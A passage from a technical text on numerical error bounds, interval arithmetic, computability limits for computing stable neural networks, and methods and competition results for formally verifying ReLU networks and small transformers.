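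The error bound for a sum of n products separates the effect of the algorithm from the sensitivity of the problem. The algorithm's rounding errors are equivalent to changing the inputs by a relative amount of at most nu/(1 − nu), where u is the unit roundoff. The relative error of the result is at most this factor times the condition number, (|a₁b₁| + … + |aₙbₙ|)/|a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ|. If positive and negative products nearly cancel, the condition number is large, and even a good algorithm can return a sum without a single correct digit.

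This happens in the training of neural networks. Netay (2025), in *Algorithms and data structures for automatic precision estimation of neural networks*, extended PyTorch to count how many bits of each number are certain to be correct. A small network was trained to recognize handwritten digits in batches of 60 images. In two of the eleven batches for which Netay prints results, the *loss*, the number that training tries to reduce, had no digit that was certain to be correct, although the network classified 56 and 51 images correctly. Netay concludes that these batches produced meaningless corrections to the network. But training computes those corrections from the network's intermediate values, so they can be accurate even when the loss is not.

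### Order matters

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives an example of how the order of operations can change a result. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, evaluating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 needs 54 bits and rounds to 2⁵³. Reordering the terms as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Floating-point addition is therefore not *associative*, meaning that the grouping of the terms can affect the sum.

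Both results are within the error bound, which exceeds 1 for terms this large. But a compiler that rearranges a sum may change the answer, and a parallel machine that adds partial results as they arrive may give different answers on different runs.

### Intervals that contain the answer

The bounds so far require somebody to analyze the algorithm. *Interval arithmetic* lets the machine compute a bound as it goes:

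1. Replace each input with an interval whose two ends are machine numbers and which contains the input.
2. For each operation, find the lowest and highest results that the two intervals allow. For [a, b] + [c, d] these are a + c and b + d. For [a, b] − [c, d] they are a − d and b − c. For multiplication, take the smallest and largest of the four products of the ends. Division works in a similar way, unless the divisor's interval contains zero.
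3. If an end is not a machine number, round the lower end down and the upper end up. This is called *outward rounding*.

A machine that keeps three decimal digits can bound 5 × (1/3 + 1/7) by computing with intervals. The fraction 1/3 becomes [0.333, 0.334], and 1/7 becomes [0.142, 0.143]. Their sum is [0.475, 0.477]. Multiplying by 5 gives [2.375, 2.385], which outward rounding widens to [2.37, 2.39]. The exact value, 2.38095…, lies inside. As long as the machine rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, the final interval always contains the exact result, even if nobody has analyzed the algorithm, but it may not contain the result another machine computes in ordinary arithmetic.

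The intervals can become much wider than necessary when a variable appears more than once. If x lies in [0, 1], then x − x is 0, but the rule for subtraction gives [−1, 1], because it treats the two appearances as unrelated numbers. Similarly, x(1 − x) never exceeds 0.25 on this range, but multiplying [0, 1] by [0, 1] gives [0, 1]. The ranges in abstract interpretation cause false alarms for the same reason.

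One common remedy is to rewrite the expression so that x appears only once. For example, x(1 − x) equals 1/4 − (x − 1/2)², which gives exactly [0, 0.25] when the rule for squares excludes negative results. Another is to cut the range into pieces and bound the expression on each. Ten equal pieces lower the upper limit for x(1 − x) to 0.3, and a hundred lower it to 0.255. But with ten variables, cutting each range into ten pieces makes ten billion boxes.

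### Exact arithmetic

A program can avoid rounding in addition, subtraction, multiplication and division by storing each number as a fraction of two whole numbers of unlimited length. Most square roots cannot be stored exactly this way. The whole numbers also grow as the program runs. If a program starts with x = 1/10 and repeatedly replaces x with x(1 − x), the first results are 9/100 and 819/10,000. None of these fractions can be simplified, so the number of zeros in the denominator doubles each time. After 30 rounds, the denominator has more than a billion digits.

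Fixed-width integer arithmetic is also exact until it overflows. *EmuGEMM* (2026) builds precise matrix products from 8-bit integers, which the hardware multiplies and sums in 32-bit integers without rounding. Each product of two 8-bit integers is at most 16,384 in magnitude, so the sum of up to 131,071 of them always fits in 32 bits.

### A theorem proved with rounded numbers

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published three simple equations for the motion of a heated fluid. Computer simulations of them trace a butterfly-shaped path in three dimensions that winds around two centers and apparently never repeats. But nearby paths separate so quickly that a rounding error soon puts the simulation on a completely different path. For decades nobody could rule out that the true paths eventually settle into a repeating loop. In 1998 the mathematician Stephen Smale included the question in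 a list of problems for the next century.

In 2002, Warwick Tucker published a proof that the butterfly pattern, the Lorenz attractor, exists and is chaotic. He chose a plane that the paths keep crossing and covered part of it with small rectangles. For each rectangle, a program using interval arithmetic with outward rounding computed a region that contains every path starting there, up to the point where it crosses the plane again. When a region grew too wide, the program cut it into smaller pieces. The results showed that paths starting in the covered part of the plane always return to it, and that the flow stretches the distances between them, which is necessary for chaos. Most of the deciders in the Busy Beaver proof also looked for a set of configurations that a machine can never leave.

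Paths that pass close to one resting point of the equations can take arbitrarily long to return, so no program could follow them all. Tucker bounded their behavior near that point with a separate mathematical argument. The rest of the proof depends on the program being correct and on the machine rounding the lower end of every interval down and the upper end up.

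## When the best answer exists but no algorithm can approximate it

When rounding makes a result too inaccurate, a program can usually repeat the calculation with more digits. For some optimization problems, this doesn't help. A best answer exists, but no algorithm can come within a certain distance of a best answer on every input, no matter how many digits it uses.

### Computable real numbers

A real number x is *computable* if some program, given any whole number n, returns a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of x. √2 and π are computable, but most real numbers are not, because there are far more real numbers than programs.

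If all programs that take no input are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the sum of 2⁻ⁱ over every program i that eventually stops is not computable. A computer can approach this sum by running all the programs side by side and adding 2⁻ⁱ when program i stops. The total gets arbitrarily close to the sum, but no algorithm can tell how close it is. An algorithm that could would decide the halting problem, because once the total is less than 2⁻ⁱ below the sum, program i will never stop if it hasn't already.

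Even for computable numbers, no algorithm can always determine whether two of them are equal. For any program p, let r be 2⁻ᵐ if p stops after m steps, and 0 if p runs forever. The number r is computable because an algorithm can find it to within 2⁻ⁿ by running p for n steps and returning 2⁻ᵐ if p has stopped by then, or 0 if it hasn't. An algorithm that could determine whether r equals 0 would also determine whether p stops. As with the treatment rates in the consistent reasoning paradox, an algorithm can confirm that two numbers differ whenever they do, but it can't always confirm that they are equal when they are.

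### Two valleys

Consider the function f(x) = min(|x + 1|, |x − 1| + r), where r is a small number that may be positive, negative or zero. Its graph has one valley at x = −1, where the function equals 0, and another at x = 1, where it equals r.

The lowest value is the smaller of 0 and r. Given r to within 2⁻ⁿ, a program can compute the lowest value to within 2⁻ⁿ, so this value is computable. The function reaches it at −1 if r is positive, at 1 if r is negative, and at both points if r is zero.

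Suppose an algorithm can request approximations of r, and always returns a point less than 1 away from a lowest point. We can show that it fails:

1. Let r be 0, and answer every request with 0. The algorithm stops after finitely many requests, the most demanding of which asked for an accuracy of 2⁻ᵐ.
2. If it returns a point at or to the left of 0, the same answers would have been correct for r = −2⁻ᵐ. The only lowest point is then 1, which is at least 1 away.
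3. If it returns a point to the right of 0, the answers would have been correct for r = 2⁻ᵐ, and the only lowest point is −1.

For any single value of r, one of the programs "return −1" and "return 1" is right, but no one algorithm works for all values. Some other functions reach their minimum only at non-computable points, so even a program written for one such function can't approximate any of those points to every accuracy.

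An algorithm can approximate the lowest point if that point is unique. When r is known not to be zero, the algorithm can request more precise values of r until its sign is clear. For a continuous function on a limited range, it can cut the range into small pieces, bound the function on each, and discard the pieces that can't contain the minimum. It repeats this with smaller pieces until all the remaining ones are close enough together. If there are two lowest points, pieces around both will always remain, however small the pieces get.

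With costs of 0.1a² and 0.2b², the generator program has exactly one cheapest split for every demand, so an algorithm can approximate that split to any accuracy. If each generator instead had a fixed price per megawatt, choosing the cheaper one from approximate prices would be as hard as choosing the faster of the two treatments.

Many programs minimize a function of several variables by adjusting one variable at a time. *Iterative Optimization of Multidimensional Functions on Turing Machines under Performance Guarantees* (Boche, Pohl and Poor, 2025) shows that this method can fail even when the function has infinitely many computable lowest points. In one example, a single step of the method isn't computable. In another, the method always approaches a non-computable lowest point. Its results keep improving, but no stopping rule can guarantee how close they are to that point.

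As with the treatments, choosing the wrong option when two are nearly tied barely worsens the objective value. The mistake matters when people need the solution itself, as in medical imaging.

### Reconstructing an image from too few measurements

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner often takes fewer measurements than the image has pixels. If x is the list of N unknown numbers that describe the image, the scanner records m numbers y = Ax + e, where A is a known matrix, e is noise, and m < N. Many images fit the same measurements, so programs look for one that also has a simple description.

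The *LASSO*, a standard method for this, minimizes λ(|x₁| + … + |xₙ|) plus the squared misfit between Ax and y. The first term favors solutions in which most entries are zero, and the constant λ sets its weight.

A case with two unknowns and one measurement shows how this can go wrong. Let λ = 1, let the measurement be 0.501, and let the two entries of A be a₁ and a₂. If a₁ is 1 and a₂ is very slightly smaller, the solution is (0.001, 0). If a₂ is 1 and a₁ is very slightly smaller, the solution is (0, 0.001). If both are 1, every way of dividing 0.001 between the two unknowns is a solution.

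An algorithm that receives only approximations of a₁ and a₂ can't always tell these cases apart. The solutions (0.001, 0) and (0, 0.001) are about 0.0014 apart, so any answer is at least 0.0007 away from one of them. The answer (0.0005, 0.0005) is within about 0.0007 of a solution in every case. The algorithm can therefore get three correct decimal digits here (an error of at most 10⁻³), but not four. With a measurement of 0.6 instead of 0.501, it can get only one.

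### The theorems of Colbrook, Antun and Hansen

In *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022) prove results of this kind for networks that reconstruct x from y. They consider the LASSO and two related methods, one of which, *basis pursuit*, minimizes the sum of absolute values subject to a limit on the misfit.

Each problem consists of a matrix A and a finite set of measurement vectors. For every whole number n, the training data contain:

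- the matrix and the measurement vectors, each to within 2⁻ⁿ;
- for each measurement vector, a solution to within 2⁻ⁿ, but of the problem with the approximate matrix and measurements.

The algorithm can therefore obtain any finite accuracy, but it must stop after reading a finite amount of data. If the approximations of a₁ and a₂ are equal, the algorithm can't rely on the solutions in the data to tell which solution is correct, because the data may contain (0.001, 0) even when the true solution is (0, 0.001).

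For every such problem, there is a network that returns an exact solution for each measurement vector. In the case with two unknowns, it can be a network that always returns (0.001, 0) or one that always returns (0, 0.001). The difficulty is finding out which one is correct.

The main theorem holds for any whole number K of at least 3 and any positive whole number L. It states that there is a class of problems for which all of the following are true:

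| Correct digits | Can an algorithm train such a network for every problem in the class? |
|---|---|
| K | No, and no randomized algorithm succeeds with a probability above 1/2 on every problem |
| K − 1 | Yes, but no fixed amount of training data is always enough |
| K − 2 | Yes, with L items of training data |

"More training data" here means more precise copies of the same samples, because each problem has finitely many samples and the theorem counts every approximation of a sample as a separate item. The middle row is like comparing two numbers that are certain to differ. The comparison always ends, but no number of digits fixed in advance is enough for every pair.

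Randomizing the algorithm helps little. Suppose two problems have the same approximations up to the point where the algorithm stops, and no answer is accurate enough for both. If the algorithm is right about one with 70 percent probability, it is right about the other with at most 30 percent probability. Choosing between their answers with a coin toss gives a 50 percent chance of being right about each, and repeating the run doesn't help because nothing in the data shows which answer was right.

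The theorem would hold even for a machine that could solve the halting problem, so it holds for a different reason than Rice's theorem does. The algorithm lacks information, because everything it has read is consistent with several problems that have different answers.

Colbrook and colleagues trained two types of network on 8,000 samples from classes built for K = 1, 3 and 6, with 20 unknowns and 19 measurements. For K = 1, the errors were about 0.30 and 0.26, above the required 0.1. Improving the accuracy of the inputs from 2⁻¹⁰ to 2⁻³⁰ made almost no difference. The errors were about 0.003 for K = 3 and a few millionths for K = 6. In all three cases, the networks reached K − 1 digits but not K. These results agree with the theorem, although the inputs came from the classes that the theorem shows to be hard.

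In *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) similarly prove that there are networks that approximately minimize standard training cost functions, but that no randomized algorithm can compute with probability above 1/2.

### How the result depends on the input

*Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware* (Boche, Fono and Kutyniok, 2022) shows that the barrier remains when every input is a computable number and the computer is a Turing machine. The paper uses the weakest common definition of a computable function, *Banach–Mazur computability*, which requires only that the function turn every computable list of inputs into a computable list of outputs.

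The function that returns 1 for positive numbers and 0 for zero fails even this test. Let rᵢ be 2⁻ᵐ if program i stops after m steps, and 0 if it never stops. The list r₁, r₂, r₃, … is computable, but the list of outputs is not, because it would show which programs stop. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok prove that basis pursuit and the LASSO also fail the test when certain parameters are small, and that no algorithm can guarantee accuracy beyond a certain limit.

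An algorithm can approximate the best answer to these problems on an idealized machine that receives real numbers exactly and compares them in one step, but not if the machine receives only approximations. Analog hardware, sometimes proposed as a way around this limit, also measures its inputs with limited accuracy.

The same distinction applies to *linear programming*, which means minimizing a linear cost under linear constraints. When every number in a linear program is a fraction, computers can solve it exactly, because they can compare fractions exactly. But *Trustworthy AI in numerics* (Haugen, Stepanenko and Hansen, 2025) reports that when the input is approximate, some classes of linear programming, basis pursuit and LASSO problems have an error threshold. Algorithms can guarantee any error above the threshold, but none can guarantee an error below it. For the LASSO and similar problems,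 the threshold can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on the class. The paper cites *The extended Smale's 9th problem* (2021), among other works, for these results.

In *Computability of Optimizers*, Lee, Boche and Kutyniok (2023) report similar limits for problems in artificial intelligence, financial mathematics and information theory. No Turing machine can approximate the best point for these problems to within a certain constant error.

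### Are the failing cases special?

The theorems show that hard classes exist, but not that a given application belongs to one. If no algorithm can compute the tenth digit for a class of problems, that doesn't affect someone who needs only three digits.

But the hard cases can be difficult to recognize. Colbrook and colleagues built their classes so that the relevant condition numbers are at most 1, which would normally suggest an easy problem. In the case with two unknowns, a condition number that considers only very small changes misses the jump. If a₁ and a₂ differ, a small enough change doesn't switch the solution. If they are equal, there are many solutions, and the solution after a small change is still close to one of them.

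An additional condition on A can rule such cases out. In the lecture slides *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, Colbrook explains that if A has the *robust null space property*, any point with nearly minimal cost is near the minimizer, up to a small error, which isn't true for every A. The property means roughly that any change to x that barely affects the measurements must be spread over many entries. The case with two unknowns lacks this property, since moving 0.001 from one entry to the other hardly affects the measurement.

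When the property holds, an algorithm can construct accurate and stable networks, which Colbrook and colleagues call FIRENETs. If x is close to having few nonzero entries, the error shrinks exponentially with the number of layers until it reaches a level determined mainly by the noise. For the kind of sampling used in MRI, a suitable random choice of measurements gives A the property with high probability.

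Colbrook and colleagues suggest that their theorems help explain why trained networks are often unstable, meaning that tiny changes to the input can ruin the output. In their main example, small, deliberately chosen disturbances make the network AUTOMAP produce badly distorted brain images. But a FIRENET withstands disturbances at least as large for the same image and matrix. An algorithm for computing a stable network therefore did exist, so non-computability doesn't explain AUTOMAP's instability.

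The preprint of the paper, *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, gives a more direct reason. If a network correctly reconstructs two very different images from nearly identical measurements, a tiny change in the measurements is enough to make it return the wrong image.

### Replacing real numbers with whole numbers

Real computers store numbers with a fixed number of digits, and people often describe data that way too. Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024) show in *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* that this *quantization* removes many of the barriers. Numbers with a fixed number of decimal places behave like whole numbers, which a program can compare exactly.

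If a network with whole-number parameters produced the training data, and we know how many layers and units it has, an algorithm can always find a network of the same shape that reproduces the data exactly. It can try every list of whole-number parameters in turn until it reaches one that fits, and at least one does. Boche, Fojtik and colleagues also note that every classifier on a finite set of inputs is computable, because a program can store the answers in a table. Neither method is practical for a large network or for images.

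Rounding the inputs also changes the problem. If a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 1 + 10⁻²⁰, rounding both to 16 decimal places makes them equal. A program can then return (0.001, 0). This solves the rounded problem exactly, but the solution to the original problem is close to (0, 0.001). The same paper proves that when the original problem isn't computable, no algorithm can always tell whether the rounded version gives nearly the same answer.

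For such problems, there is also no general method for recognizing every input on which a program fails. Boche, Fojtik and colleagues conclude that, in some situations, digital systems can't detect their own failures. A program can still abstain near a tie, as in the treatment problem. If there is a gap between the classes of possible inputs, such as one class between 0 and 1 and another between 2 and 3, comparing an approximate value with 1.5 always tells them apart.

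### Error bounds after training

A user who can't get a guarantee about a training algorithm may still get one about the network it produced. Haugen and colleagues obtain such guarantees for networks that solve *partial differential equations*, which describe how quantities such as temperature change in space and time.

A simpler equation shows the principle. Let u be the unknown solution of u′ = −u with u(0) = 1, and suppose a program proposes v(t) = 1 − t + t²/2 for times from 0 to 1:

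1. Put v into the equation. If v were exact, v′ + v would be 0, but it is t²/2. This remainder is the *residual*.
2. The error v − u starts at 0. The residual adds to it over time, while the equation itself only makes existing errors shrink.
3. The error is therefore never larger than the area under t²/2 from 0 to 1, which is 1/6.

The actual error at t = 1 is about 0.132, but we can compute the bound without knowing u or how the program found v.

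Training usually makes the residual small at selected points, but it could be large between them. Haugen and colleagues therefore divide space and time into cells. They calculate the residual at the center of each cell and use the network's parameters to bound how much it can change within the cell.

They tested the method on networks for the heat equation in one, two and three spatial dimensions. The root-mean-square error was at most 0.0051, 0.0037 and 0.0056 respectively at every time. These bounds are 0.7 to 1.6 percent of the initial root-mean-square temperature. For the wave equation, the bounds were 0.026 to 0.040 in a stricter measure that also counts errors in slope and velocity. The theorems behind the bounds assume exact arithmetic, so a complete proof must also account for rounding.

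The number of cells grows quickly with the dimension. The three-dimensional wave equation took a billion cells, and the proven bound on the residual was still about 3.6 times the residual's estimated size. In one dimension, the bound and the estimate differed by less than 1 percent.

The checking procedure keeps dividing the cells until it can prove that the error is below a chosen limit. If the bound is too pessimistic, the procedure may run forever even though the network is accurate enough. Haugen and colleagues also describe a search that checks a whole sequence of networks side by side and returns the first one it can certify. This search always ends if some of the networks come arbitrarily close to the true solution in a suitable sense, but training is not guaranteed to produce such a sequence.

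The method works because each of these equations has exactly one solution, and any proposed solution with a small residual must be close to it. The LASSO problem with two unknowns lacks this guarantee. Duality, a standard way of proving lower bounds on the objective value, can certify that the value at (0.001, 0) is almost the lowest possible, but near a tie, that doesn't show that (0.001, 0) is close to the solution.

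## Proving a property of a trained neural network

Haugen and colleagues obtained their error bounds by examining a network after training. The same approach works for specifications unrelated to differential equations. The verifier takes the trained parameters as fixed and must show that the output satisfies a given inequality for every input in a bounded set. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) write this requirement as a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output, like Hoare's specifications for programs.

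The best-known specification is *robustness*. An image classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. It is robust around an image if its output stays the same whenever each pixel changes by at most a small amount ε. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2021) shows a picture of a car that a network classifies as a bird when every pixel is made brighter by 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. The picture consists of 3,072 numbers. Even if each number can only go down one step, stay the same or go up one step, there are 3³⁰⁷² possible pictures, too many to test one by one.

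### Networks of ReLU units

Many networks consist of layers of *rectified linear units*, or ReLUs. Each unit computes z, a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, and outputs ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). A unit is *active* when z is positive, so that it outputs z, and *inactive* when it outputs 0.

Once we know which units are active, the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The network is therefore *piecewise linear*, meaning that its input space divides into regions with flat boundaries and the output is linear within each region. Linear programming can quickly find the highest output in one region, but a network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ regions, one for each pattern of active and inactive units. The networks for ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, have 300 units each. That allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns, although many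 never occur.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a specification of this kind. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. Here the certificate can be the pattern of active units, since linear programming can use it to find a violating input. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, so a fast algorithm for any of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

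The hardness proof is a reduction from 3-SAT. This problem asks whether some choice of yes-or-no values satisfies a list of conditions such as "p or q or not r". Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test problems that encodes such lists as networks with one hidden layer. A network of the same size can work like this:

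- Each variable becomes an input between 0 (no) and 1 (yes).
- Each condition becomes one unit. For "p or q or not r" the unit is ReLU(r − p − q), which equals 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds.
- The first output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it reaches 1 only if every condition holds.
- For each variable x, two more units compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1). This is 0 when x is 0 or 1, and positive in between. The second output adds up these values, so it is 0 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1.

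The specification is that no input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. It is false exactly when the list of conditions has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would solve 3-SAT quickly.

Like undecidability, NP-completeness doesn't imply that any particular network is hard to verify. Even networks built from 3-SAT problems can be easy to verify. In the 2026 competition, four tools solved all 100 test problems of this kind, which had up to 100 variables, under time limits that averaged about 100 seconds.

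An input that violates a specification is a short proof that the specification is false. Most computer scientists believe that some true specifications of this kind have no short proof.

### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest method applies interval arithmetic to the network, layer by layer. Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two units and one output:

- h₁ = ReLU(x)
- h₂ = ReLU(−x)
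- y = h₁ + h₂

The specification is that y is at most 1.5. It holds because y equals the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1.

*Interval bound propagation* finds that x and −x both lie between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ both lie between 0 and 1. Adding these ranges gives a range of 0 to 2 for y, which is correct but doesn't prove the specification. The method treats h₁ and h₂ as unrelated, just as interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of x in x − x, so it allows for both being 1 at once.

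Splitting the input range at 0 solves this. For x between −1 and 0, h₁ is 0 and h₂ lies between 0 and 1, so y is at most 1. For x between 0 and 1, h₂ is 0 and h₁ lies between 0 and 1, so y is again at most 1. The two halves cover every input, so the specification holds.

Interval bound propagation stores only a lower and an upper bound for each unit, and takes little more time than running the network a few times. Developers can also use it during training to produce networks whose ranges stay narrow. In a deep network trained without it, the ranges usually grow from layer to layer until they are too wide to prove anything useful.

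### Branch and bound

*Branch and bound* turns the splitting into a general procedure:

1. Compute a bound on the output over the current set of inputs. If it satisfies the specification, this set is finished.
2. Otherwise, search the set for an input that violates the specification. If one turns up, the specification is false.
3. Otherwise, split the set in two and repeat from step 1 on both parts.

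The specification is proved when no sets remain. If time runs out first, the verifier answers "unknown".

Splitting the input range works well for ACAS Xu, whose networks have five inputs, but it produces too many boxes for an image with 3,072 numbers. Verifiers for images therefore usually split on a unit, assuming it is active in one branch and inactive in the other. In the example, h₁ is active when x is above 0, so splitting on h₁ gives the same two halves as splitting the input range.

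Only *unstable* units, which can be active for some inputs in the set and inactive for others, need splitting. Their number can matter more than the network's size, and it depends on how the network is written. For x between 0 and 1, the stable unit ReLU(x) equals ReLU(x − ½) − ReLU(½ − x) + ½, which has two unstable units. One set of test problems in the competition, Relusplitter, uses this effect to make networks harder to verify without changing what they compute.

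### Linear relaxation

A better bound can avoid many splits. Suppose a unit's sum z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Then ReLU(z) is never above the line that rises from 0 at z = l to u at z = u, and never below the line αz, for any slope α between 0 and 1. *Linear relaxation* replaces the unit with these two lines, then rewrites them in terms of earlier layers until they depend only on the inputs.

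In the example, the upper lines are h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds them, x cancels and the result is y ≤ 1, which proves the specification without any split.

The lower bound depends on the slopes. A slope of 1 for h₁ and 0 for h₂ gives only y ≥ x, and x can be −1. Setting both slopes to 0 gives y ≥ 0. The CROWN family of verifiers uses such bounds, and α-CROWN adjusts the slopes step by step to tighten them. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, but a poor choice can make the bound too loose to prove the property.

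Relaxation alone isn't always enough, as the example shows with two more units, h₃ = ReLU(2x − 1) and h₄ = ReLU(−2x − 1), and a second output, w = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄. The maximum of w is 0.5, at x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. At x = 0, all four units are 0, but the lines also allow h₁ and h₂ to be 0.5 each while h₃ and h₄ are 0, which makes w = 1. Relaxation therefore can't give an upper bound on w below 1.

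Splitting at 0 makes the bound exact. For x between 0 and 1, h₁ equals x, and h₂ and h₄ are 0. With a slope of ½, h₃ is at least x − ½, so w is at most x − (x − ½) = 0.5. By symmetry, the same bound holds for the other half.

Linear relaxation takes more time and memory than interval bound propagation. Müller and colleagues calculate that the number of operations grows as n²N³ for a network with n layers of N units. Their verifier GPUPoly skips the many multiplications by zero in image networks, and it proved robustness for a 34-layer network with about a million units in roughly 34.5 milliseconds. Memory is often the tighter limit, because standard implementations keep all their matrices on one graphics processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts methods for training large models to spread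 the matrices over several processors.

### Mixed-integer encodings

A third method describes each unstable unit exactly and gives the whole problem to an optimization solver. For a unit with output h and a sum z between l and u, it adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four conditions:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·a
- h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a is 1, the second and fourth conditions force h to equal z. If a is 0, the first and third force h to be 0. A solver for *mixed-integer programs*, in which some variables must be whole numbers, can then find the network's highest output.

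This method needs no relaxation and can use commercial solvers that specialists have improved for decades. But the solver may have to consider both values of a for every unstable unit. Müller and colleagues report that such exact verifiers did not scale to the networks they studied. The method works best on small networks, after linear relaxation has narrowed the range between l and u for each unit.

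The methods give these upper bounds in the example:

| Method | Bound on y (true maximum 1) | Bound on w (true maximum 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | 2 | 2 |
| The same, after a split at 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear relaxation | 1 | 1 |
| The same, after a split at 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mixed-integer program | 1 | 0.5 |

### What verifiers can solve

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, compares verifiers on shared test problems. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams took part that year. Thirteen tools took part in July 2026. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. The time limits averaged 141 seconds. Every tool ran on one rented cloud computer.

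The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branch and bound and uses mixed-integer programs for smaller networks. It solved 3,164 problems, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 violating inputs. Its results varied widely between groups of problems:

| Problems | Parameters per network | Number of problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advisories (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
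| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Power grids | 4,000 to 680,000 | 69 | 99% |
| Images in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| Images, with small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 62% |

The overall share depends on which problems people submitted. Nearly a third of them concern the tiny sentence classifiers, while the CIFAR-100 problems exclude those that a basic version of CROWN could already prove. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its specifications allow only one pixel to change. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for violations and then tries linear relaxation without splitting, solved 46 percent of the main track.

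Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one, but the organizers still recorded 1,135 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid violating input. Of these, 955 came from a new tool, Agate, whose developer found a late bug in the code that wrote out violating inputs. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58, α,β-CROWN had one, and five tools had none.

These counts can miss errors because nobody knows the right answer to most of the problems in advance, so a false proof is detected only if another tool finds an input that violates the property. Some tools also returned "holds" without a proof. SobolBox can do so when sampling and optimization fail to find a violation, and its developer calls these answers unsound. Two others, NNV and n2v, include a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

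On the transformer problems, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200, while no other tool reported more than 123. The people who chose these problems had removed any in which they found a violation, and warn that the remaining ones may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also had ten penalties on other problems. Its perfect score is therefore weak evidence that all 200 specifications hold.

Requiring proofs that a separate checker can examine would help. The competition for logic solvers already requires them for answers of "unsatisfiable", and the organizers of VNN-COMP name such a requirement as a long-term goal. Such proofs would be useful for tools like vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 problems solved and no recorded errors.

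### What the specifications say

A specification for ACAS Xu consists of ranges for five numbers that describe the positions and motion of two aircraft, and an inequality involving five scores, one for each possible advisory. One of the original specifications requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Engineers can read such a specification and judge whether it expresses what they want.

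When a network has few inputs, a specification can even cover every state the system is meant to handle. One group of problems in the competition concerns controllers with two to six state variables. The task is to determine whether the system, once inside a region designated as safe, always stays there. Three tools solved all twelve problems and found that six of the specifications were true.

Robustness covers far less. It compares a network's choices on images close to a single example, so a proof for one photograph of a car does not apply to the next photograph. Researchers therefore report *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved robustness. Ladner and colleagues report that one network trained to be easy to verify had an accuracy of 83.5 percent on small color images and a certified accuracy of 66 percent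 for changes of up to 2/255. For changes of up to 8/255, a network trained for that range had an accuracy of 57 percent and a certified accuracy of 35 percent. These figures are averages over a test set, and a new image has no guarantee until a verifier has checked it.

The sentence problems come closer to specifying how a chatbot should behave. One of the two classifiers detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The designers generated rewordings of each question, converted each wording into a list of 30 numbers with a language model, and enclosed the lists for each question in a box. The classifier has to recognize every point in the box as such a question. Counting the boxes for the second classifier, which handles questions about medical safety, α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found violations in the other 662.

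A proof for one of these boxes covers only the small classifier, not the language model that produces the 30 numbers, and it doesn't cover rewordings that fall outside the box. A violation may be a point that no actual sentence produces, so 662 violations do not mean that 662 questions have a wording that fools the classifier.

"The chatbot behaves well" specifies neither a bounded set of inputs nor an inequality on the output. A language model returns a score for every possible next token at each step, but whether the finished answer is honest or harmful depends on the whole text and on facts outside the model. A second model could score answers, serving as the judge that Melo and colleagues assumed, and a verifier could then try to prove that the score stays above a limit. That proof would be only as reliable as the second model's scores.

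### Transformers and language models

Attention makes transformers harder to verify than plain ReLU networks. It multiplies together quantities that each depend on the input, and it uses exponentials, so the network is no longer piecewise linear and the verifier needs further relaxations. The transformers in the competition had two or three layers and classified only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly. Their designers also replaced one standard component with a simpler one to make verification easier. Even so, α,β-CROWN proved robustness to changes of 1/255 for just 123 of the 200 problems.

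DeepSeek-V3, a language model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, about 4,900 times as many as VGG-16 and almost nine million times as many as the larger of the two transformers. Manino and colleagues say that scaling verification beyond a few million units remains a challenge.

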